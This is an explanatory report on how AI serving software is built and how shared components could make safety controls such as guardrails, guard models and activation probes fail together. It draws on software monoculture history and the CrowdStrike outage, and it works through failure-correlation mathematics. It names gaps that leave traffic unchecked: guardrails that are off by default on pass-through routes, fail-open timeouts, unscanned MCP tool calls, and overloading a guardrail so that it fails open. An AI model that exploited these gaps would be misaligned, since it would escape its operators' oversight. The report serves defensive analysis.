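# Shared AI serving software and the risk that safety controls fail together

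## How a request passes through AI serving software, and where safety controls sit

AI serving software runs a trained language model to answer requests from people and programs. It loads the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, onto accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips), converts incoming text into the form the model works on, and converts the results back into text. Many organisations use a ready-made serving framework for this, also called an inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. They often put a gateway in front of it, which is a program that routes requests between applications and models, and they attach safety controls from other suppliers. Together these programs make up the inference stack.

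Many AI serving stacks contain the same few packages, so a fault in one package might weaken several safety controls inside one organisation, or the same control in many organisations on the same day. How serious that risk is depends on which software each control runs on and the assumptions built into the control. Following one request through the stack is the easiest way to see both.

### From the customer's message to the answer

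For example, a shop might run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, as its customer-service assistant. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant can call a tool, in this case a small program that looks up orders.

The message reaches the gateway first. LiteLLM, a common open-source gateway, picks the model that will answer, holds the keys needed to reach it, and calls any input guardrails, which are rules, classifiers or models that check text and can block it. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists some that mask personal data, some that look for prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions), and one that has a second language model score each request from 0 to 100. An operator can run a guardrail before the model starts, or alongside it to save time. If a guardrail running alongside the model blocks a request, the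 customer doesn't receive the answer, but the model keeps generating it and the operator still pays, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

The software next turns the conversation into a single text, because a chat model can only continue a sequence. A chat template joins the messages (the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question, any earlier replies) with control tokens, special markers that usually show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example of two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral 7B base that use different markers, and warns that the wrong ones would make their performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. *Chat Templates*, an older Hugging Face post that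 introduced the mechanism, describes the usual result of a wrong format as "severe, silent performance degradation".

Templates are commonly short scripts in the Jinja language. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead uses a Python program that builds the model's input directly. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* describes how the framework implements this step in both Python and Rust, and treats anything a user or tool supplies as ordinary text, never as a control marker.

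The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the tokenizers of many open-weight models. Mistral AI maintains its own tokenizer library, mistral-common.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request from there through vLLM's code as it stood in August 2025. The scheduler puts the request in a waiting queue and decides at each step which requests the model will process. vLLM joins the chosen requests into one long sequence and runs the model on them together, using position numbers and masks to stop each request from drawing on the others' tokens. The question about the parcel may therefore share a pass through the model with questions from many other customers, and they stay separate only if vLLM's bookkeeping is correct.

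The model first reads the prompt, then normally adds one token to the answer with each pass. To avoid repeating all the earlier work on every pass, vLLM keeps a key-value cache. This holds the attention state of every token so far, which is the set of intermediate values the model uses to process later tokens. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and gives the blocks of finished requests to new ones. It also uses a hash (a short fingerprint of the tokens) to detect when a new request opens exactly as an earlier one did, and reuses the stored blocks. The shop's standing instructions, which are identical in every conversation, then need computing only once. Here too, the separation between requests depends on details. When Kimi K3's cache moves between machines with different block sizes, vLLM writes zeros over the parts that the transfer did not fill, so that stale data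 from previous requests cannot leak through.

The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of chip. FlashAttention and FlashInfer are two common kernel libraries. The arithmetic produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler, which is part of the serving framework, then picks the top-scoring token or draws one at random, weighted by the scores. The loop repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. If the operator needs output in a set format, a library such as XGrammar works out which tokens the format allows at each step, and the framework rules out the rest by setting their scores to minus infinity. The detokenizer turns the token numbers back into text, normally with the same library that split the input into tokens.

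A model can only request an order lookup by writing text that describes a call to the order program. A tool-call parser then has to find that description and turn it into a structured request. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists a separate parser for almost every model family, and the operator has to name the right one when starting the server. In the mode where the model chooses whether to use a tool, vLLM by default extracts calls from free text, so the arguments may be malformed. An operator can choose a stricter setting that constrains the model's output as it is generated. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* describes a second set of parsers in the company's Dynamo serving software, which falls back on the underlying engine's parser for models that Dynamo does not cover. Once the call is parsed, the shop's own application runs the lookup and sends the result back as a new message, which travels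 the whole path again.

The gateway can then send the finished answer to an output guardrail, often the same product that checked the input. The gateway also writes a log entry or forwards one to a logging service such as Langfuse.

### What each control relies on

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This protection is stored in the weights, so it travels with the model and needs no extra software, but it still depends on the chat template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that, in six small models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, the decision to refuse depends heavily on the template markers between the user's text and the reply. This makes it plausible that a formatting error would weaken refusals. The study did not measure by how much, because it altered the models' internal states at those positions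 rather than serving the models with a faulty template.

Everything else is a separate program that someone has to install. The simplest kind is the text filter, such as a word list, a pattern for card numbers or a small classifier. Filters usually sit at the gateway, before the chat template on the way in and after the detokenizer on the way out. They rely on the text they check being the text the model reads and writes, but the two match only roughly. The template adds material after the input filter has finished, and a filter may check only part of what the customer's application sent. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, on a guardrail from the security company Palo Alto Networks, states that the guardrail does not scan tool definitions. For requests in Anthropic's message format, the guardrail by default checks only the latest user message on the way in.

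Guard models are language models that classify text as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, presents one that anyone can download. The model reads the operator's written policy along with a user's message, a model's answer or a full chat, and reasons before giving a verdict. Because it is a full language model, it needs its own serving framework. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, gives commands for running it on vLLM and SGLang. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, tested the smaller version on its own build of vLLM 0.14.

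A check by a guard model therefore sends a second request through most of the path above, with its own template, tokenizer, scheduler, cache, kernels and sampler. Formatting matters as much for this request as for the first. According to the model card, the model will not work correctly outside OpenAI's "harmony" format. Another parser then has to turn the guard model's prose reply into a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a library that adds an instruction to the policy so that the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE, and maps that word to a block or a pass.

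If the shop serves both its assistant and its guard model with the same release of vLLM, a fault in that release can affect both, but many faults affect only one model family on one kind of chip. Luu recounts in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that version 0.20.0 broke OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when operators split the model across several chips. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so a shop that ran one as its guard on that setup might well have lost the guard while a Llama assistant kept working.

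Activation probes sit deeper, inside the engine. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest probe takes the activations from one layer near the middle, multiplies each list by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the prompt, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. On prompts about cyberattacks, the best probes performed about as well as a classifier built by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Google now runs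 such probes in Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar design, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

A guard model could in principle run on different software from the model it checks, but a probe reads the monitored model's own activations, so it shares the template, the tokenizer, the cache and every kernel up to the layer it reads. A probe also assumes that the activations in service resemble those in training. Kramár and colleagues found that this assumption fails easily, as probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. They studied shifts caused by the prompts, but a numerical fault in a kernel would also disturb the activations, and it would affect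 both the monitored model and the probe.

The operator decides which tools the assistant may call and with what arguments, and the application or the gateway enforces these limits after the tool-call parser has run. The shop, for example, might allow lookups and forbid refunds above 50 euros. If the parser misses a call, the limit is not checked, but the tool usually does not run either, so this error is mostly harmless to safety. Calls that reach a tool by a route where no check runs are more worrying. LiteLLM's documentation describes one such route for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. If the operator has not switched the Palo Alto guardrail on for all traffic, calls to these tools can go unscanned, because the gateway does not apply the original request's choice of guardrails to them.

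Logging comes last, so earlier failures affect the log. A gateway logs only what passes through it, in the form in which it passes. If someone inside the organization sends requests straight to the vLLM server, the gateway has no record of them, and if a parser discards part of an answer, the log lacks that part too. Even complete records can be hard to link. Some scans of MCP tool calls get a made-up transaction number, so Palo Alto's dashboard does not group them with the conversation that caused them.

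Controls at the gateway also work only if the gateway calls them. An operator can set up LiteLLM to forward some requests to another service unchanged, and LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* notes that guardrails are off on these routes until someone enables them. A careful operator will find this documented default, but bugs are harder to find. In March, a contributor proposed a code change to LiteLLM (2026) to fix a bug in which guardrails attached to a particular model never checked its finished answers unless the answers were streamed, that is, sent piece by piece. There was no warning that the checks had not run. A bug like this disables every guardrail attached in that way, regardless of its maker or quality.

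### Failing open and failing closed

Guardrails often run as remote services, which can time out. When one does, the gateway either lets the request through unchecked, so the control fails open, or blocks it, so the control fails closed.

Gray Swan's Cygnal, which scores text for policy violations, fails open by default on the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for a response, then lets the request proceed and logs that the guardrail failed to respond. The Palo Alto guardrail on the same gateway fails closed by default, so the customer gets an error message if the scanning service is down. An operator can reverse that setting to stay online. Requests then pass with the label "unscanned" after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, but a wrong password still blocks everything. The guardrail from Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring tools, does both by default. It blocks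 requests when the gateway cannot reach it, but lets them pass when it is reachable and one of its internal checks fails to finish.

Failing open and failing closed both have drawbacks. A shop whose assistant only answers questions about parcels may reasonably prefer to run it without checks for an hour rather than lose service. But a guardrail that fails open gives attackers a reason to overload it. And if many customers of one guardrail provider keep failing open as the default, an outage at the provider removes the check for all of them at once.

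These settings apply only to failures that the gateway can detect. LiteLLM accepts a reply from Cygnal if it is in the right format, reports no error and contains a number from 0 to 1. It counts anything else as a failed check. A faulty guardrail that returned 0.02 for everything would pass, so setting it to fail closed would not help. This would be a silent failure, a fault that changes results without a crash or an error message.

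### Dependencies and vulnerabilities

These programs all depend on other software packages. The packages that vLLM's developers chose to build on, such as FlashInfer and Transformers, are its direct dependencies. The packages that those depend on are its indirect (or transitive) dependencies. An organization that installs vLLM gets all of them, including many its staff have never heard of. Installation tools download them from a package registry, a public collection of software. Most AI software is written in Python, whose main registry is PyPI and whose usual installation tool is pip.

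Pip generally fetches the newest version of a package that the other packages allow, unless someone asks for a particular one. Luu describes how this broke vLLM's own tests, which passed on a Monday and crashed on the Wednesday with no relevant change to vLLM's code. Hours later, the team worked out that the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer. Transformers and several indirect dependencies caused the same kind of breakage. The project now pins its test environment, meaning it fixes the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. It updates the list only at intervals and runs all the tests each time. Pinning protects against surprises in new releases, including malicious ones, but it also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the list.

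When researchers find a security flaw in published software, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library that many organisations ran as an indirect dependency without knowing it. The same mistake in two separate products can receive two numbers, so there can be more CVEs than distinct mistakes.

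The Log4j flaw allowed remote code execution, the most serious common type of flaw. An attacker could send a message over the network that made the receiving machine run a program of the attacker's choosing. On a machine that serves a model, that program may be able to read every prompt, change a probe's threshold, or return answers that bypass the output filter, all without the attacker having to trick the guardrails. On a gateway, it may reach the keys, the guardrail settings and the logs together.

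## What a software monoculture is, and the argument that it makes safety controls fail together

A software monoculture is a population of systems whose software is so similar that one fault can affect most of them. The word comes from farming, where one disease can kill a whole field of genetically identical plants. The security specialist Dan Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005) that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply it to computers, in 1997.

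Fred Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, defined a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run apparently identical software components "for some or all services". By this definition, a thousand companies with different applications can be a monoculture if most of them use the same tokenizer. The definition doesn't specify how large a majority counts as "most". Systems that are only "apparently" identical may differ in version, settings or chip, and some faults appear only in one combination of these. Whether a group of systems is a monoculture therefore depends on which component and which fault are being considered.

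### Five things that are easily confused with it

Market concentration describes how sales or users are divided among suppliers. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A perfect monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 2,500 counts as very concentrated (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020, *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*). But concentration is different from monoculture, because a monopolist could in principle build every customer's copy differently, and hundreds of competing firms could all install the same free library. Geer argued in 2005 that Microsoft could break "the monoculture without breaking the monopoly" by sealing its old, insecure Windows code inside a virtual machine on a new platform. Sales figures are even less useful for a framework like vLLM, which anyone can download for free.

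A single point of failure is one running system that many others depend on. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange between the security specialists Geer and Aucsmith, Geer gives the examples of the GPS satellites, the Fedwire payment system and the approach radars at Reagan National Airport. The owner of such a system can guard it and keep a duplicate. A monoculture consists of many separate copies of the same software, and a spare copy doesn't help because it has the same fault. A guardrail that customers reach over the network at its supplier's data centre is a single point of failure, but the same guardrail becomes part of a monoculture when it is installed as a library on each customer's own server. The 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that translated web names into network addresses, hit a single point of failure. It disrupted 69 internet companies, by Geer, Jardine and Leverett's count,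 because all of them sent their queries to Dyn.

A common interface, such as MCP, lets programs from different suppliers work together. If two suppliers each write their own code for MCP, a programming error in one product affects only that product, but a mistake in the standard affects both. For this reason, Schneider counts successful standards as a form of monoculture.

Copied code makes systems more alike than they appear. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation using operating systems from ten vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, provided the vendors had not shared code. If the developers of one serving framework copy a flawed function from another, both frameworks have the flaw, so counting frameworks overstates the diversity of the software.

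Many applications may also use the same model. This is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*, and according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), it makes errors that would have been peculiar to one decision-maker common to all. If a hundred shops ran one Llama model on a hundred different engines, a prompt that gets the model to act against its training might work on all of them, although they share no serving code. Applications that run different models on one engine share that engine's faults, and their models may also have weaknesses in common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) argues that models which look different can have the same weaknesses if developers trained them on similar data or on one another's outputs. It measures this by the smallest number of distinct attacks that together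 compromise a chosen share of the models. A similar measure would be useful for software, because a population with many products is still close to a monoculture if one or two faults would bring most of it down.

### Two hard cases

Suppose two serving frameworks have their own schedulers and parsers, but both call FlashInfer to compute attention. If they use the same FlashInfer release and the same kernel on the same kind of chip, an error in that kernel would affect both frameworks, while a bug in one framework's scheduler would affect only that framework. An operator who runs the assistant on one framework and its guard model on the other is therefore protected against a scheduler bug affecting both models, but not against a kernel error doing so.

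When operators run twenty different versions of one framework, it is harder to say whether they form a monoculture. The spread of versions protects against a fault in a new release, because most operators haven't installed it yet. When vLLM 0.20.0 broke OpenAI's gpt-oss models on some Blackwell setups, anyone still on an earlier release was unaffected. But all twenty versions share any flaw that has been in the code since the beginning. A fault in something they all fetch from the same place while running, such as an updated list of attack patterns, can also affect every version.

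### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) discusses Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its publisher, a trade body called the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

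They argued that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit something unique and indispensable, or it can spread uncontrollably from machine to machine, which they called cascade failure. The Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) spread so quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against a worm that can reach all of them, so only using different kinds of machines limits the damage. Microsoft's customers couldn't rely on patches either. The patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck, and Microsoft was issuing a new patch about every six days, faster than most users could install them.

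Much of *CyberInsecurity* is about Microsoft rather than monoculture. The report estimates that Microsoft's operating systems should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. It bases this on the amount of code rather than on a count of flaws, assuming that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. The argument about monoculture doesn't depend on this estimate, because a carefully written program with one bad flaw would be just as dangerous if everyone ran it.

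Geer and colleagues saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on other operating systems so that customers could switch. They also proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They wrote that this limit would make the monoculture risk moot. That seems too optimistic, since half of an industry could still stop on the same day.

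Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* that diversity costs money. Airlines standardise their aircraft even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Bradner thought the 2003 argument accurate but irrelevant, because it would be nearly impossible to find more than three usable operating systems for personal computers.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, made the more basic objection that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". Their reasoning appears in the Air Force report, which they wrote after the workshop in October 2007. The Air Force was about to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers, and wanted to know how dangerous that was. Birman and Schneider answered that the danger depends on the kind of attack.

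Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine was set up. A monoculture helps against these because experts can work out one safe configuration and copy it everywhere, whereas in a mixed population someone will almost certainly have misconfigured a machine. LiteLLM's pass-through routes are a modern example of a weakness these attacks can exploit, because guardrails stay off until an operator enables them. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and Birman and Schneider agreed that a monoculture makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit the trust between machines in a network. An attacker who gets into any machine can use it to reach the rest, so a mixed network offers more ways in because it has a greater variety of flaws.

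They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and to add automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without altering what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, could place parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on each computer. An attack that depends on a particular address then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over.

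This defence only works some of the time, and it turns break-ins into outages, which the Air Force could not always accept either. It also carries over poorly to AI serving software. Schneider notes that the methods did not handle interpreted languages, and much of the code in gateways and serving frameworks is written in Python, an interpreted language. The random changes also preserve what the program does, including its mistakes, so a chat template that leaves out a marker will leave it out in every randomised copy.

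The case for the Air Force's monoculture also depended on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind. The workshop participants had no data on this, and Schneider suggested that the National Security Agency could check.

To some extent the two sides were answering different questions. Geer and colleagues worried that everything would fail at once, which diversity makes less likely. Birman and Schneider also asked how easily an attacker could get in somewhere, which can be easier when the software is diverse. Which risk matters more depends on what one break-in leads to. Geer calculated in 2005 that in an office of 5,000 computers, where one infection spreads to all, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per user gives even odds of losing the whole office. In such an office, more ways in would be a serious problem. If the machines are well separated, the chance of a common failure matters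 more.

*Software Monoculture* (Bruce Schneier, 2010) finds three flaws in the argument of the 2003 report, which Schneier had helped to write. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and antivirus software, which is why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive. Third, an organisation can afford only a little diversity, and Schneier thinks two systems are hardly better than one. That last point is more convincing where a single break-in exposes everything. It seems too strong where the aim is to keep something running, since a hospital that loses half its computers is much better off than one that loses them all.

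A software monoculture can also help with defense. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that identical copies of a program share the work of monitoring for flaws and attacks, so that a copy that detects one can alert the others.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

In 2024, CrowdStrike's security product Falcon failed on millions of computers. Unlike a worm outbreak, this failure did not involve an attacker. Falcon monitors a computer for signs of attack, and part of its sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends its sensors small files that describe new attack techniques.

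CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a definition, introduced in February 2024, that gave one type of file 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first files all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a criterion other than a wildcard in that field. The program that validated such files was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. The sensors then read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

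CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air, and customers who could not get health care or reach their banks. It took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

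Customers could already keep some of their computers one or two sensor versions behind, as CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes. But that choice covered only the sensor program, and the small files went to every version. A customer who had spread its machines over several versions could therefore lose all of them together, unless some still ran a version older than 7.11. Using different operating systems did help, because computers running macOS or Linux do not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, and they kept working.

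The computers failed together because CrowdStrike sent the same file to all of them at once, not because anything spread from one to another. A slower release would have limited the damage even if every computer ran the same software. CrowdStrike now sends such files to successively larger groups of machines, with a check at each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. The crashes were at least easy to notice. Had the computers kept running without protection, their owners might have believed they were safe.

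### The argument about AI in six premises

The worry is that a shared fault in AI serving software could weaken safety controls without anyone noticing, in one organisation or in many. Many organisations would be affected at once only if they shared the faulty software and the fault reached them at about the same time. The full argument has six premises, and the last concerns the remedy.

1. Few components serve most deployments. A count could refute this, by showing that operators are spread over many unrelated frameworks, or that most requests go to companies with private serving software of their own. It isn't obvious what to count, though. CrowdStrike's file reached under 1% of Windows machines, and a framework with a modest share of all deployments could matter in the same way if banks and hospitals had chosen it.

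2. Safety controls depend on those components. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) recommends the serving platform as the place to filter harmful content and limit request rates, because all the traffic is visible there. But a monitor there sees only the framework's own record of messages and tool calls, as Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, points out, and it will miss anything absent from that record. The premise would be false if operators ran their most important controls on separate software with its own copy of the traffic. It would also be in trouble if researchers broke a shared component on purpose and the controls went on detecting as much as before.

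3. Faults reach many users close together. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) warns that failures in inference engines can affect many users and applications at once. However, those users may all be customers of one server. To affect many organisations, a fault has to strike many separate servers within a short time. Upgrade records would count against this if they showed that operators install new releases months apart and that maintainers usually repair a fault before most operators have it. With an old security flaw the timing depends on the attackers instead. Every server may have had the flaw for years, and the danger begins when someone finds it.

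4. The faults weaken controls and do not merely stop the service. A crash like CrowdStrike's would not count. Liao confirmed 18 faults that come closer, in 11 software projects. In one of them, a detector in the guardrail library NeMo Guardrails recognised forbidden text and returned a positive result, but the library never passed that result on to the step that blocks, and the text went out. Fourteen of the 18 affected a point at which the software decides whether to block, change or redirect something. Liao picked cases that were feasible to reproduce, and left out crashes and controls that failed closed. The collection proves that such faults exist, but it can't show how common they are. A broad sample in which nearly every fault crashed the service or blocked traffic would refute the premise for practical purposes.

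5. Backup controls do not catch what gets through. Safety engineers often picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when the slices are AI systems, the holes may line up. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question and errors at random, the figure would be about a third. Those were test questions, not attacks on guardrails, and the overlap came from the models, not from the software that served them. The premise would fail if tests of real stacks showed that a second control catches the cases the first one missed about as often as it catches any others. It would also fail if operators commonly had a backup that a serving fault cannot touch, such as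 a person who approves every refund.

6. Different software would lower the total risk. One way to refute this would be to show that separately written programs make the same mistakes anyway. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program in three languages. Many of the versions still failed in common. Whether human teams writing serving frameworks would do better is a separate question. The premise could also be false for the reason that worried Birman and Schneider, if a second framework brought in more new flaws than it gave protection against old ones. And even if different software did lower the risk, an operator would have little reason to pay for it if slower updates or better tests achieved the same for less.

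## The mathematics of failures that share a cause

An operator who stacks two guardrails relies on the second to catch what the first misses. This works less well the more their mistakes overlap.

### Two filters on the same requests

Suppose every request to a shop's assistant passes through two filters. The first misses a share p₁ of the harmful requests and the second misses a share p₂. If a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the filters fail independently, and together they miss a share p₁p₂. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would let 1% of them through.

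The general formula takes a few steps. Score each filter 1 for a harmful request that it misses and 0 for one that it catches. The first filter's average score is p₁, and the standard deviation of its score is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The two scores multiplied together give 1 only when both filters miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the two scores is, by definition, the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, φ (phi), which is 0 for independent filters and positive for filters that tend to miss the same requests. Rearranging gives:

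joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two filters that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. If φ is 0.4, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points, and the joint miss rate is 4.6% instead of 1%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged an AI agent's actions, so 0.4 is not an extreme choice.

The second filter is still worth having, although correlation makes the gain smaller than the operator expected. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 100. An independent second filter would stop 90 of those, and one with a φ of 0.4 would stop 54. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that a second control reduces the misses whenever it blocks anything the first lets through.

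φ can reach 1 only if the two filters miss exactly the same requests, and in that case their miss rates must be equal. If one filter misses 1% and the other 10%, the better filter catches at least nine-tenths of what the worse one misses, so their scores cannot agree everywhere. With p₁ as the smaller rate, the highest possible φ is √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))), which here is about 0.30. At that value, every request that gets past the better filter also gets past the worse one, and the worse filter adds nothing. Between two filters that both miss 10%, the same φ of 0.30 would leave the second filter stopping 63% of what the first missed. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its value as a share of the maximum.

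A given φ also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when misses are rare. If φ is 0.1, two filters that each miss 10% have a joint miss rate about twice what it would be if they failed independently. For two filters that each miss 0.1%, the joint rate is about a hundred times the independent rate.

The formula applies only when both filters see the same requests in the same form. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that a control early in a stack may alter a prompt before the next control reads it. They also warn against correlating the results of separate attacks, each tuned to beat one filter, because the misses then come from different prompts. The joint miss rate describes a mix of requests, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who finds one wording that passes both filters and sends it repeatedly.

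### When one fault breaks both controls

The filters in that example were working normally but missed some hard cases. A control can also break outright, for instance when an update to a serving framework garbles a guard model's prompts. The risk then depends on how often the control is down and whether its backup is down at the same time.

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. They call it common-cause failure, the failure of several components because of one shared fault or event. The most common model is the beta-factor model. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. The model attributes a fraction β of the failures of each channel (here, each control) to causes that affect every channel, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that affect only that channel.

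Let p be the chance that a control is out of action on a given day. Both controls are out if a common cause strikes, which has probability βp, or if each fails for its own reasons, which has probability ((1 − β)p)². To a close approximation:

joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent.

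Nearly all of that total comes from the common causes, so the usual improvements have limited effect. If engineers halve p, the joint rate falls to about half, whereas it would fall to a quarter if the failures were independent. Adding a third control with the same exposure lowers the original rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Adding a second control can never cut failures by more than a factor of 1/β, which is ten in this example, however reliable each control is.

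Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to that cause. In the CrowdStrike failure, the root cause was the faulty definition, and the coupling factor was that every computer received the same file at the same time. An operator can reduce root causes through better testing and reduce coupling through separation or different software.

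It is hard to know what β to use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers in a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, can give 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and that its scores seem arbitrary. Both checklists were designed for industrial equipment, so the 10% used here is only an illustration. β could be much higher for two guard models that run on the same release of vLLM.

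The model also assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. This assumption is too pessimistic for faults such as the one in vLLM 0.20.0, which could have disabled one guard model and left another from a different family working.

For two equally reliable controls that rarely fail, β and φ are almost equal. In the example, β is 0.10 and φ is 0.099. But β is the share of a control's failures that come from a shared cause, while φ measures how strongly the two controls' failures are correlated for any reason. Two controls with no component in common can therefore still have a high φ.

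### Why separately built programs miss the same cases

Guardrails from two suppliers almost never have a φ of zero, even if the suppliers share no code and have never spoken to each other, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Their model gives every input x a difficulty, θ(x). This is the proportion of programs that would fail on x, out of all the programs that people might write for the task. Now pick two programs at random, with neither choice affecting the other. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². To get the overall rate, average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

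chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plainly worded and a typical filter misses 4% of them. The other 10% are disguised, and a typical filter misses 64% of those. Overall, a filter misses 10%. If two filters fail independently on each kind of request, both miss 0.16% of the plain requests and 41% of the disguised ones. Both therefore miss 4.2% of all harmful requests, and φ is 0.36, although the filters share nothing. A request that one filter misses is more likely to be disguised, so the other filter is more likely to miss it too.

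The gap can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they fail together 0.37% of the time. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

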